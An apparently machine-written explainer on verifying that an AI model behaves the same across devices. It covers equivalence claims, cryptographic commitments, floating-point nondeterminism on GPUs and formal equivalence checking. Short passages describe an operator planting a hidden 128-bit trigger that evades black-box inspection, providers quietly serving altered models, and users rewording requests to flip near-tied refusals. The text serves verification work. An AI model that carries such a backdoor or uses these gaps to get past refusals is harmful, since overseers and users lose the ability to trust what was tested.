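# Cryptographic Proof That an AI System Behaves the Same on Different Devices

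## What it means for two devices to run the same AI system

A trained neural network consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. The file can be copied, so one model may run in a data centre, on a laptop and on a vehicle's computer. Engineers call each running copy, with its weights, software, settings and hardware, a deployment. People often need to know whether two deployments behave the same, usually because they examined one and depend on the other. Cryptographers, hardware engineers and formal verification specialists have each worked on how to show this to someone who trusts neither operator, but no single protocol solves the whole problem. Their methods support different claims, and evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

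Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, found that the same model file gave different answers on two devices. They were testing which small language models could choose mission-level actions for a drone, such as continuing a search or returning to base, first on a Mac and then on a Qualcomm RB3, a small development board for robotics. The model LFM2 2.6B scored 69.30% on the Mac and 68.30% on the board over 2,000 multiple-choice questions, a gap that could easily arise by chance. But its answers differed on 224 of the 1,999 questions it processed, about one in nine. Only the Mac was right on 79 of these, only the board was right on 59, and both were wrong on the other 86. The researchers reran 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred each time.

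Suppose an aviation authority approved the drone based on the Mac results and now asks whether the board runs the system it approved. The operator can correctly say yes, meaning that the file is the same and the score is about the same. An inspector who compares the answers one by one can also correctly say no, meaning that some of the answers differ.

### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

Let f and g be the two deployments and X the set of inputs that a claim covers. For an input x, f(x) is a list of scores, one for each answer the model could give, and fᵢ(x) is the score of answer i. In a language model, the possible answers at each step are tokens, which are words or word fragments.

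The weakest claim is that both deployments loaded the same weights. With W for the weights in f and V for those in g:

W = V

No input appears in the formula, so by itself the claim implies nothing about what either machine computes.

Decision equivalence means that both deployments make the same final choice:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x), for every x in X

Here argmax picks out the answer with the highest score. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give this definition in formal terms, and also the next one, tolerance equivalence, in which no score may differ by as much as a stated bound ε:

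maxᵢ |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| < ε, for every x in X

Other measures of distance between the two lists can replace the maximum. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends the tolerance definition for networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle, and the decision definition for classifiers.

Chatbots add a complication. They normally draw each token at random, with probabilities that the model computes, so one deployment may give two different replies to the same question. Comparing replies word by word is then pointless, and the useful claim concerns the probabilities. If P(y | x) is the probability that f replies y to x, and Q(y | x) the probability that g does, the two have the same output distribution when

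P(y | x) = Q(y | x), for every x in X and every reply y

Bitwise equivalence, the strongest claim, is that the two machines compute exactly the same numbers, down to the last binary digit:

f(x) = g(x), for every x in X

Some uses require bitwise equivalence, meaning that both devices compute results that match in every bit. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) concerns one such use, compression in which a model predicts the next piece of a file. The machines that compress and decompress the file must compute the same predictions, and slight differences often turn the decompressed file into nonsense. Bitwise equivalence is hard to get because computers round after each arithmetic operation, and different hardware adds and rounds in different orders.

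The five claims are only roughly ordered by strength. Bitwise equivalence implies the three claims about outputs ranked below it, but it doesn't imply that the weights match, because renumbering a network's hidden units changes the file without changing the function, apart from rounding. A tolerance doesn't guarantee the same decision either. If f prefers one answer by a lead of 2ε or more, changes smaller than ε in each score cannot overturn it, but they can overturn a narrower lead. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) describes a photograph that the original model labels a golden retriever, with probability 0.14 against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel. After conversion to a lower-precision phone format, the model labels it a cocker spaniel, at 0.16 against 0.12.

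Two machines can also give the same answer while assigning different probabilities to the options. Michelson and colleagues ran a different model, H2O Lightning 4B, on 100 questions and got the same answer from both machines on 97. On 32 questions, however, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. A drone that acts only when the probability passes 0.5 could behave differently on the two machines even when the preferred answer is the same.

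Eleftheriadis and colleagues also point out that equivalence within a tolerance is not transitive. If a manufacturer replaces a controller five times, and each version stays within ε of the one before, the last version may differ from the first by almost 5ε.

Which claim is useful to an outsider depends on how they intend to use it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a study that ran one model on two different GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), with the same server software and requests. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, but all nine of the study's conclusions that the researchers recomputed came out the same, and no configuration's accuracy moved by more than 0.010. That is good enough for a scientist who reports averages, but not for an investigator who wants to know why a particular vehicle turned left.

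### One input or every input

Each formula about outputs makes a claim "for every x in X", so the claim is stronger when X is larger. If X holds a single recorded input, such as one logged request, anyone with both machines can check the claim by running that input on both. X can also hold every input the model could ever receive. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers replacing an image classifier with a smaller, faster one, and calls it "highly unlikely in practice" that the two agree on every possible image. The book suggests a more limited X, made up of a finite set of images and all the slightly brighter or darker versions of them.

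Proving that two networks agree throughout even a modest region of inputs is hard. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that, for two networks of a common, simple type, deciding whether they make the same decision throughout a region is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for proving that none exists takes unmanageably long in the worst case.

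Testing many inputs falls between the extremes, and people tend to read too much into the results. Rane compared an original set of models with 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision and found no changed decisions. The test used 7,854 images for each image model. By the usual statistical bound, zero changes in 7,854 trials rules out, at 95% confidence, a change rate above 0.04% on images drawn in the same way. A service that handles a million such images could still see up to 400 changed decisions without contradicting the test. The bound does not apply to inputs that an adversary chooses.

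Who picks the inputs also matters. An operator who knows the test questions in advance can make sure the two machines agree on those. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for showing bank examiners that a lending model meets agreed limits, deals with this by using a random value from the examiner to select which rows of data the check covers.

### What must match besides the weights

A statement that f and g are equivalent has no definite meaning until somebody has said what f and g are. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for testing models that outside companies host, accordingly defines its task as checking an endpoint against a trusted reference "under a stated configuration". For a language model, that configuration has to include at least the following:

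- The prompt template, which is the text that the server wraps around the user's message, and the rules that cut text into tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists templates among the likely reasons why identical open-weight models perform differently at different providers.
- The sampling settings and the random seed. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable, but the same paper warns that it does not guarantee identical output. The number of requests that a server happens to process together can change the arithmetic, and the paper names this as the most common source of numerical noise.
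- The precision, meaning the number of bits per value, along with the way the operator reduced it. Engineers who convert a model to 8-bit numbers use a sample of inputs to choose the scales. Rane converted one image model twice by the same recipe, with two different samples of 256 images, and the two results disagreed with each other on 3.44% of inputs.
- The software versions and the hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) traces differences to the GPU generation, to the mathematical libraries and to the program that schedules the computation.
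- The tools. If a model can search the web or read a sensor, two deployments that receive different results are working on different inputs from that moment on, and a comparison has to replay the recorded results to both.

Default settings can make such a list inaccurate without anyone noticing. Rane found that one widely used converter, when asked for 32-bit arithmetic, uses a faster and less precise mode for some operations by default, which changed nine of one model's decisions.

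### Committing to a model, and what a hash cannot show

The prover is the party that claims a computation was done correctly, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. The terms come from cryptography, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also apply them to states, and note that under some agreements each state has to be both at once.

A prover who wants to make claims about a model must first pin down which model. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, in such a way that nobody knows a feasible method of finding two files with the same string. A commitment is built on the same idea. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains it through an insurance company that has passed an audit and must assure its customers that it still uses the audited model, which it wants to keep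 private. The company computes

com = Commit(m; ρ)

from the model m and a random string ρ, and publishes com. The commitment is hiding, because com leaks nothing about m, and binding, because the company cannot feasibly open the same com to a different model later. The random string is there for the sake of secrecy: without it, a competitor who guessed the weights could hash the guess and see whether it matched.

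Since models run to many gigabytes, provers often arrange the hashes in a tree. For a model cut into four blocks, A, B, C and D, the prover hashes each block to get a, b, c and d, then hashes a with b to get ab, c with d to get cd, and ab with cd to get the root. The prover sends the verifier only the root. If the verifier later asks for block C, the prover sends C together with d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab, and compares the result with the root. A substituted block would produce a different root. For a model of about a million blocks, the prover sends only 20 hashes along with the requested block, and the verifier never needs the rest of the file.

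After committing to a model, the prover can prove that a computation used it. The soundness error of such a proof is a bound on the probability that a false claim passes the check. If one round of checking catches a false claim at least half the time, forty independent rounds miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a scheme in which a lender gives its auditor a proof, a key for checking it and a commitment to the approved model. The auditor can then confirm that the approved model produced a given credit score.

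A commitment to the model's weights ties such a proof to a particular model. *ZK-SR117* acknowledges that its present implementation lacks a separate commitment to them, so a valid proof shows only that some circuit compiled from some weights produced the reported statistic.

Matching hashes by themselves show even less, because a hash only identifies a file, and an operator can hold the right file while a different model answers the requests. Even when the right file is loaded, it can give different answers on two machines, as the drone experiment shows, although those machines also differed in their software, so the hardware alone may not be to blame. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a larger case at Anthropic, which serves its Claude models on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google hardware under what it calls "strict equivalence standards". Three faults still degraded the replies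 in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and at the worst hour affected 16% of the requests to one model. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler error that sometimes dropped the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic blamed infrastructure alone for all three, so comparing weight hashes would presumably have found nothing wrong.

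Model files with different hashes can also make the same decisions. Rane's 34 full-precision conversions were in new formats, so their hashes would not match the original's, but they reproduced every one of its decisions.

### Who asks for the evidence

Customers have the most immediate reason to ask whether two devices run the same AI system, because most people reach a language model through a company's server and see only a reply and a model name that the company supplies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared replies from 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 endpoints served a different distribution. Providers may have reduced the precision to save money, or altered the model in some other way. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow" services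 that claim to offer official models, and several failed. The paper cautions that passing does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

Outside evaluators also worry that the model they tested is not the one the public gets. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) said that nothing guaranteed that a developer who trained a model to meet safety requirements had deployed that same model. By 2026 this had become a research field. On 17 May that year, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on assurance and verification for over 100 researchers and engineers. The workshop report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, since an evaluation is no longer valid once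 the developer modifies the model. It adds that developers also want such proof to protect against insiders who might tamper with a deployed model.

At least one developer has acted on that motive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on 19 October 2026 that the company had built a prototype, running on its live service, that checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also now signs all of its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare and harmless fault. It renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thought the old name suggested too narrow an approach. All of this is the company's own account, and a check that a company runs on itself does not yet convince outsiders.

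Regulators, such as the bank examiners and credit auditors above, are the next audience, and rival states are the hardest. Harack and colleagues argue that whether states can agree on limits to AI may depend on whether each can check the other's compliance without exposing secrets. They think that rules for computation in data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. They expect only limited success for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, so an armed version of the drone in the opening example would be among the least promising cases.

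Part of the demand for proof, as opposed to testing or inspection, goes back to a proposal about AI safety in general. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that powerful AI should run only as code that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, on hardware that can run nothing else. Their main reason was that a proof may be very hard to find, but a short, simple program can check it, so nobody needs to trust whoever produced it. The proposal does not transfer directly to comparing devices, because Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the proven code would generally not be a neural network, since the inner workings of language models looked too messy to verify. Proving that two copies of a network compute the same thing is a smaller goal, because it doesn't require showing that what they compute is safe or understanding how the network works.

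The methods that now exist, set against the claims defined above, are these:

| Kind of evidence | Claim it addresses | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weight hashes | Same weights in the file | None |
| Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware | Same weights and software loaded | None directly |
| Comparison of answers on a test set | Same decision | The test inputs, with an estimated rate for similar ones |
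| Statistical test on sampled replies | Same output distribution | The sampled prompts |
| Re-execution with an allowed margin | Outputs within a tolerance | Each input that the verifier reruns |
| Re-execution with exact comparison | Identical bits | Each input that the verifier reruns |
| Cryptographic proof of a run | The committed model produced this output | The proven run |
| Formal proof over a region | Same decision, or outputs within a tolerance | Every input in the region |

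## How much one model's outputs differ between devices

Rounding errors alone can make the same model file give different answers on two devices, and they may explain some of the changed answers in the drone experiment. A network's output comes from very long sums, and the rounding errors in them are usually too small to change a word. But a language model may pick thousands of tokens in a row, and a few of those picks are so close to ties that a rounding error can change them.

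### Why the order of addition matters

Computers normally store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation: a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent for the scale. The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Around 100,000,000 the numbers it can hold are therefore 8 apart. It has 100,000,000 and 99,999,992 but nothing in between. Now add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 in two ways:

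(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

On the second line, −100,000,000 + 1 should equal −99,999,999. FP32 cannot hold that number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result. If this sum were the score of one of a drone's options and a rival option scored 0.5, the drone would choose the first option under one grouping and the rival under the other. Two drones with the same weights and input could therefore choose differently while both followed the rules of FP32 correctly.

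Numbers inside a network are rarely so extreme, but operators usually run language models in formats with far fewer digits. BF16, a common 16-bit format, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, while FP32 stores 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078125, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 1.0 to 0.0016 first gives 1.0 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0 again. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

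A longer sum can be added in more orders. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a short program that shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times, adds them up each time, and gets 102 different totals. A single number inside a medium-sized language model can be the sum of 4,096 products.

### Why two devices add in different orders

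A GPU is fast because its many cores work at once. To use them all, a kernel (the low-level program a GPU runs for one operation) may split a long sum into pieces, add up each piece on a different core and combine the subtotals. The number of pieces affects the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. Software libraries contain many kernels for matrix multiplication and choose one based on the chip and the size of the matrices.

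*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this selection varies among three NVIDIA GPUs of different designs, the A100, the L40S and the H100. One common rule, which sets the number of pieces by the number of cores, gave 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100 for the same multiplication. Cutting the sums into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces gave five different results for each of the six matrix shapes tested. The researchers also timed a set of kernel settings on each GPU and kept the fastest, as tuning software does. The same setting was fastest on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 shapes. Repeating the search on the A100 changed the winner for one shape because two settings were almost equally fast, so two chips of the same type could end up with different kernels. A different setting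 doesn't always change the result, though, and once the researchers had removed the other sources of variation, the outputs matched on seven of the nine shapes.

The number of requests that a server handles together, called the batch size, also changes the shape of the matrices. Thinking Machines multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once as one of 2,048 rows, and got different numbers for that row, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it. Users cannot see how many other people are using the server, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines calls changing batch sizes the main reason that nearly all language model services give varying replies even at settings that should remove chance, and says the same problem affects ordinary processors and Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

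Many earlier explanations, including the one in Yuan and colleagues, attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines rejects that account for language models. The finishing order matters only if each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it is ready, and Thinking Machines argues that the computation behind a reply normally includes no such step. When it repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the bit. Cooper and colleagues tested kernels that do combine subtotals in order of arrival, and in 15 of 18 tests, 50 runs gave 50 different results. Ordinary serving software mostly avoids such kernels.

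Some of the variation arises inside the chip, where software cannot change it. NVIDIA's GPUs do most matrix multiplication on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products in one instruction. The ordinary FP32 instruction follows a public standard, IEEE 754, which determines every bit of the result, but NVIDIA does not document how its tensor cores add. Researchers have had to work it out from experiments. Those in the Hawkeye project reproduced the arithmetic of three generations of tensor cores on ordinary processors and found that the generations differ. Cooper and colleagues ran nine test multiplications on tensor cores. The A100 and the L40S gave the same result every time, and the H100 gave a different one every time. The A100 and the L40S share an instruction that the H100 replaces with another.

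Those nine tests used a format called TF32, which people can use while believing that they're computing in FP32. TF32 accepts 32-bit inputs but rounds them to 10 binary digits after the leading one so that the tensor cores can process them quickly. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, uses TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA chips when a program multiplies FP32 matrices. Cooper and colleagues had turned TF32 off in PyTorch, the framework that ran the model, but that setting didn't affect the Triton kernels, whose results still matched TF32 bit for bit in all nine tests. The worst error, measured against 64-bit arithmetic, was about 160 times as large as with true FP32.

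Google's compiler for TPUs has caused errors by adding precision rather than reducing it. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its models on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the compiler by default converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Steps that had to identify the same token as most probable then ran at different precisions and sometimes identified different ones.

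Software versions and the number of chips add further variation. *EigenAI*, whose scheme depends on identical results, requires every request to specify a driver version. Thinking Machines warns that the same multiplication may give a different result under a different version of PyTorch. The effect of software versions alone remains unclear, because neither Cooper and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues varied them. Yuan and colleagues did vary the number of GPUs that shared one model, and found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

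### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

At each step a language model computes a score z for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With only two tokens, the probability of the first is

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

which depends only on the lead, z₁ − z₂. If rounding increases the lead by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in measurements on real models. Rounding disturbed the scores by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities themselves moved noticeably only between about 0.2 and 0.8. The paper suggests that an operator could estimate how exposed a model is from a single run, by looking for tokens in that range.

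Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. The choice then changes only if rounding reverses the top token's lead over the next, measured as the difference between their logits. Cooper and colleagues recorded this lead at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a lead of 4 makes the top token more than 50 times as probable as the next. But at about 1% of positions the lead was below 0.1, which makes the top token at most about 1.1 times as probable. Moving between GPU types in BF16 typically shifted the lead by 0.063.

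These measurements allow a rough estimate of how soon two devices part ways. The share of positions with a lead smaller than x is about ρx when x is small, and the paper puts ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Half of the shifts favour the token that is already ahead and do no harm. Taking ρ = 0.1, the chance that a given token changes is

p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003

and the chance of at least one change in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which passes one half at about 220 tokens. Cooper and colleagues did the calculation properly, with the full spread of leads and shifts, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they observed. Because the share of close calls shrinks in proportion to x, arithmetic that is ten times as precise makes changes ten times as rare, but no level of precision short of exact agreement rules them out.

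One changed token affects everything after it, because the model computes each new token from the whole text so far, including the tokens it has already picked. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words. Once the tokens differ, the two devices are working on different inputs and a token-by-token comparison no longer measures rounding, so careful studies compare probabilities only up to the first token that differs.

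Researchers at Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with greedy decoding and a limit of 1,000 tokens. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. When the researchers replaced the kernels with ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

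### What the controlled studies measured

Yuan and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model ran in 12 configurations, covering every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The figures below are standard deviations over these configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition.

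| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) | Answer length in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's abstract reports "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, not gaps between the best and worst configurations. For 12 accuracy scores to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart, a difference of at least six problems out of thirty. This is the most extreme case in the study, and the set is so small that one problem moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same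 model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Its text varied far more than its score. Over 90% of its answers to the 500 problems diverged somewhere in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32.

The 12 configurations also mix three kinds of change, so the spread cannot be attributed to GPU type alone. Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of GPU type better by running three models on one GPU at a time, with the same software, prompts and batch size, on the A100, the L40S and the H100. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced a different text on at least one pair of GPUs, with a median of about 85%. These figures are higher partly because the researchers repeated each test under three seeds and counted a problem if any two GPUs disagreed even once. But batch effects explain only a small part of the differences, since reruns on the same GPU differed in 6% to 25% of comparisons for ten of the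 twelve combinations of model and problem set, and in none for the other two. When the models computed in FP32 instead, using a method called LayerCast, at most 0.51% of problems produced different texts.

Almost all of this evidence comes from NVIDIA hardware, but Fu and colleagues tested Huawei's Ascend 910 as well as three NVIDIA GPUs. They ran each of ten general-knowledge questions 50 times in BF16, alongside 1 to 15 other random questions, and recorded how the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens changed. About 90% moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. The size of the variation was almost the same on all four chips and for all the models, which ranged from 270 million to 12 billion weights. The study only compared runs on the same chip, so it doesn't show whether Huawei and NVIDIA chips give the same answers. Cooper and colleagues also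 call agreement between vendors an open problem, since the software differs as well as the hardware.

Studies disagree on whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as batch size increased from 2 to 16 on a single GPU. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with batches of 8 than with 32 on two and four GPUs, which they call counter-intuitive. Each paper offers a plausible but untested explanation for its own result. The experiments differ enough that both results may be right, so an operator can't assume that a particular batch size is safe.

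### A date that looked like a hardware fault

A change in the prompt can look like a difference between devices. Meta's Llama 3.2 models come with a prompt template that normally inserts a date before the user's question. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when a series of tests ran past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt, although every setting looked the same. If one GPU's tests ran on Monday and another's on Tuesday, the change of date looked like a difference between the GPUs. If the date changed between runs on the same GPU, it looked like random variation. Divergence reached 37.6% on tests that would otherwise have shown none. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported results. The templates of the other two models contained no date.

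The mistake is easy to repeat, since two deployments are often tested days or months apart. An investigator can catch it by comparing the exact token sequences the models received, rather than the question the user typed. If the sequences differ, comparing the outputs can't show whether the hardware affected them.

### Whether the differences affect behaviour

Outputs can differ in wording without being less accurate, as the two-GPU comparison in *What Does a Harness Repair?* showed. Yuan and colleagues found something similar when they let the models choose tokens at random and averaged over several attempts. The effect of rounding on accuracy was then hard to distinguish from chance. On the 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across six configurations in BF16 was between 0.3 and 0.6 points. On AIME'24 with 64 attempts, one reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP32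 than in BF16, which the paper attributes to the small number of problems.

Average accuracy can also stay steady when a model's outputs get worse. Anthropic reported that its August 2025 evaluations did not detect the degradation users were complaining about, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. This degradation came from faults rather than rounding, but if a benchmark can miss a fault, a steady score is weak evidence that two deployments behave alike in less common situations.

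None of these studies measured whether a model refuses a dangerous request on one device and complies on another, or whether an agent takes forbidden actions more often on some devices. They used problems in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, plus one request for a biography, and compared text, length, probabilities and correct answers. Judging by the mechanism, a shift of 0.06 will not overturn a refusal that has a wide lead over compliance, but the device may determine the outcome when the two are nearly tied. A user who wants the forbidden answer can keep rewording the request until it lands near a tie, and rates measured on ordinary exam questions put no limit on how often that would succeed.

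## Proofs that two implementations agree on every input

Cooper and colleagues measured how often three GPUs disagreed on a fixed set of problems. Such a test cannot rule out disagreement on other inputs, which a dishonest operator can exploit. Suppose the operator alters one of two drones so that it behaves as approved unless its camera image contains a 128-bit pattern that only the operator knows. An inspector who can only send inputs and read answers has to guess the pattern. Making a billion random guesses per second for a hundred years, the inspector would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding it.

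If the inspector demands a proof instead, the operator has to show that the two drones agree on every input. They don't, so no sound method can prove it, even if the inspector never finds the pattern. Formal equivalence checking is meant to produce such proofs. It is the only method of comparing deployments that covers infinitely many inputs at once, but it mostly handles small networks and small input regions, and many of its proofs assume exact arithmetic, which no device performs.

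### Equivalence as a search for a counterexample

Verifiers usually prove a claim about all inputs by searching for one input that breaks it, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. To check tolerance equivalence of f and g over a region X, an engineer gives a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, this condition:

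there is an x in X with |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≥ ε for some answer i

If the solver finds such an x, the engineer has a concrete input to run on both devices. If the solver establishes that no such x exists, the two networks stay within ε of each other throughout X. For decision equivalence, which this literature calls top-1 equivalence, the condition is

there are an x in X and answers j and k with fₖ(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) for every i, but gₖ(x) < gⱼ(x)

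so that f puts k first while g prefers j to k.

The solver also needs the networks themselves as formulas. Most networks in this research alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The smallest possible example has one input x between 0 and 1 and one ReLU:

f(x) = max(0, 0.73x − 0.20)

g(x) = max(0, 0.75x − 0.25)

The function g is f with its two numbers rounded to the nearest quarter. Up to x = 0.274 both functions are zero. From there to x = 0.333 only f is positive, and the gap between them grows to 0.043. Beyond that both are positive and the gap is 0.05 − 0.02x, which shrinks to 0.03 at x = 1. The gap never reaches 0.05, so the networks are equivalent within that tolerance on all of the infinitely many inputs. With a tolerance of 0.04, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.333.

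The proof split the inputs into cases according to which ReLUs output zero. Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so two networks with 300 ReLUs each can have up to 2⁶⁰⁰ cases. Good solvers can discard most cases in bulk, but no known method does so reliably, so equivalence checks can take unmanageably long.

### Quantizing a network and checking the result

Engineers often quantize a network, storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it fits on a small device. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, combined quantization with an equivalence check in a loop:

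1. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidates by random variation and selection, chooses how many bits each layer's weights get. It looks for the fewest bits with which the small network still makes the original's decisions on a short list of stored inputs.
2. The system writes both networks as C programs and passes them to ESBMC, a tool that searches for inputs on which a C program violates a stated condition. The condition here is that the two decisions match.
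3. If ESBMC finds an input on which they differ, the system adds it to the list and returns to step 1. If ESBMC proves that there is none, the small network is the result.

Each counterexample rules out all later candidates with the same error, so the search shouldn't need many rounds. The published results don't show how well the search uses counterexamples, because every run that finished did so in the first round.

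The largest networks CEG4N finished quantizing belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, and CEG4N took a few minutes to reduce their layers to between 5 and 14 bits per weight. The networks that classify handwritten digits have at most 35 ReLUs but 784 inputs, one for each pixel. CEG4N took hours on these and finished only when at most 10 pixels could vary. It ran out of time when all 784 could vary.

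Matos and colleagues also checked equivalence only in regions around selected inputs, one for each answer the network could give. CEG4N proved that the quantized version of one of their smallest networks, which identifies iris species from flower measurements, was equivalent to the original in those regions. Yet the quantized version classified 83.33% of test flowers correctly, against 93.33% for the original, so the two must disagree on some flowers outside the regions. An inspector who receives a proof of equivalence needs to know which region it covers before deciding how much to rely on it.

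### Larger networks

A verifier that analyses two networks separately loses a lot of information. If a unit can take any value from 0 to 1 in each network, the verifier knows only that the gap between the two lies somewhere from −1 to 1, and the uncertainty grows with every layer. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology follow the gap itself through the layers, using a tool called VeryDiff. If one network multiplies its values y by weights W and the other multiplies its values z by weights V, the new gap is

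Wy − Vz = W(y − z) + (W − V)z

Both networks receive the same input, so the gap starts at zero. It stays small if the weights are close, as they usually are after quantization or light retraining. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example of two copies of the same small network, where this method bounds the gap at exactly zero, which proves them equivalent.

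For tolerance equivalence, VeryDiff was typically more than ten times as fast as the earlier tools in eight of nine comparisons. On networks that classify particle data for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

Tracking the gap between the networks does not help prove decision equivalence, because a decision depends on how far the top answer leads inside each network, and a bound on the gap doesn't show how large that lead is. The Karlsruhe researchers argue that no method of this type can avoid the limitation. They propose a weaker claim, that the networks must agree wherever the original is confident. VeryDiff certified this claim on over four times as many test cases as α,β-CROWN. But rounding changes decisions mainly when two answers are nearly tied, and the weaker claim doesn't cover those inputs.

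None of these methods has come close to handling a language model with billions of weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reaches that size by comparing the steps of two programs rather than the numbers they can produce. Its tool, Emerge, compares a model's implementation in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used reference library, with its implementation in vLLM, a program built to serve models fast. The two may perform the same calculation differently. For GPT-2, they call different operations to multiply matrices and then add, and vLLM stores the weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped relative to Transformers.

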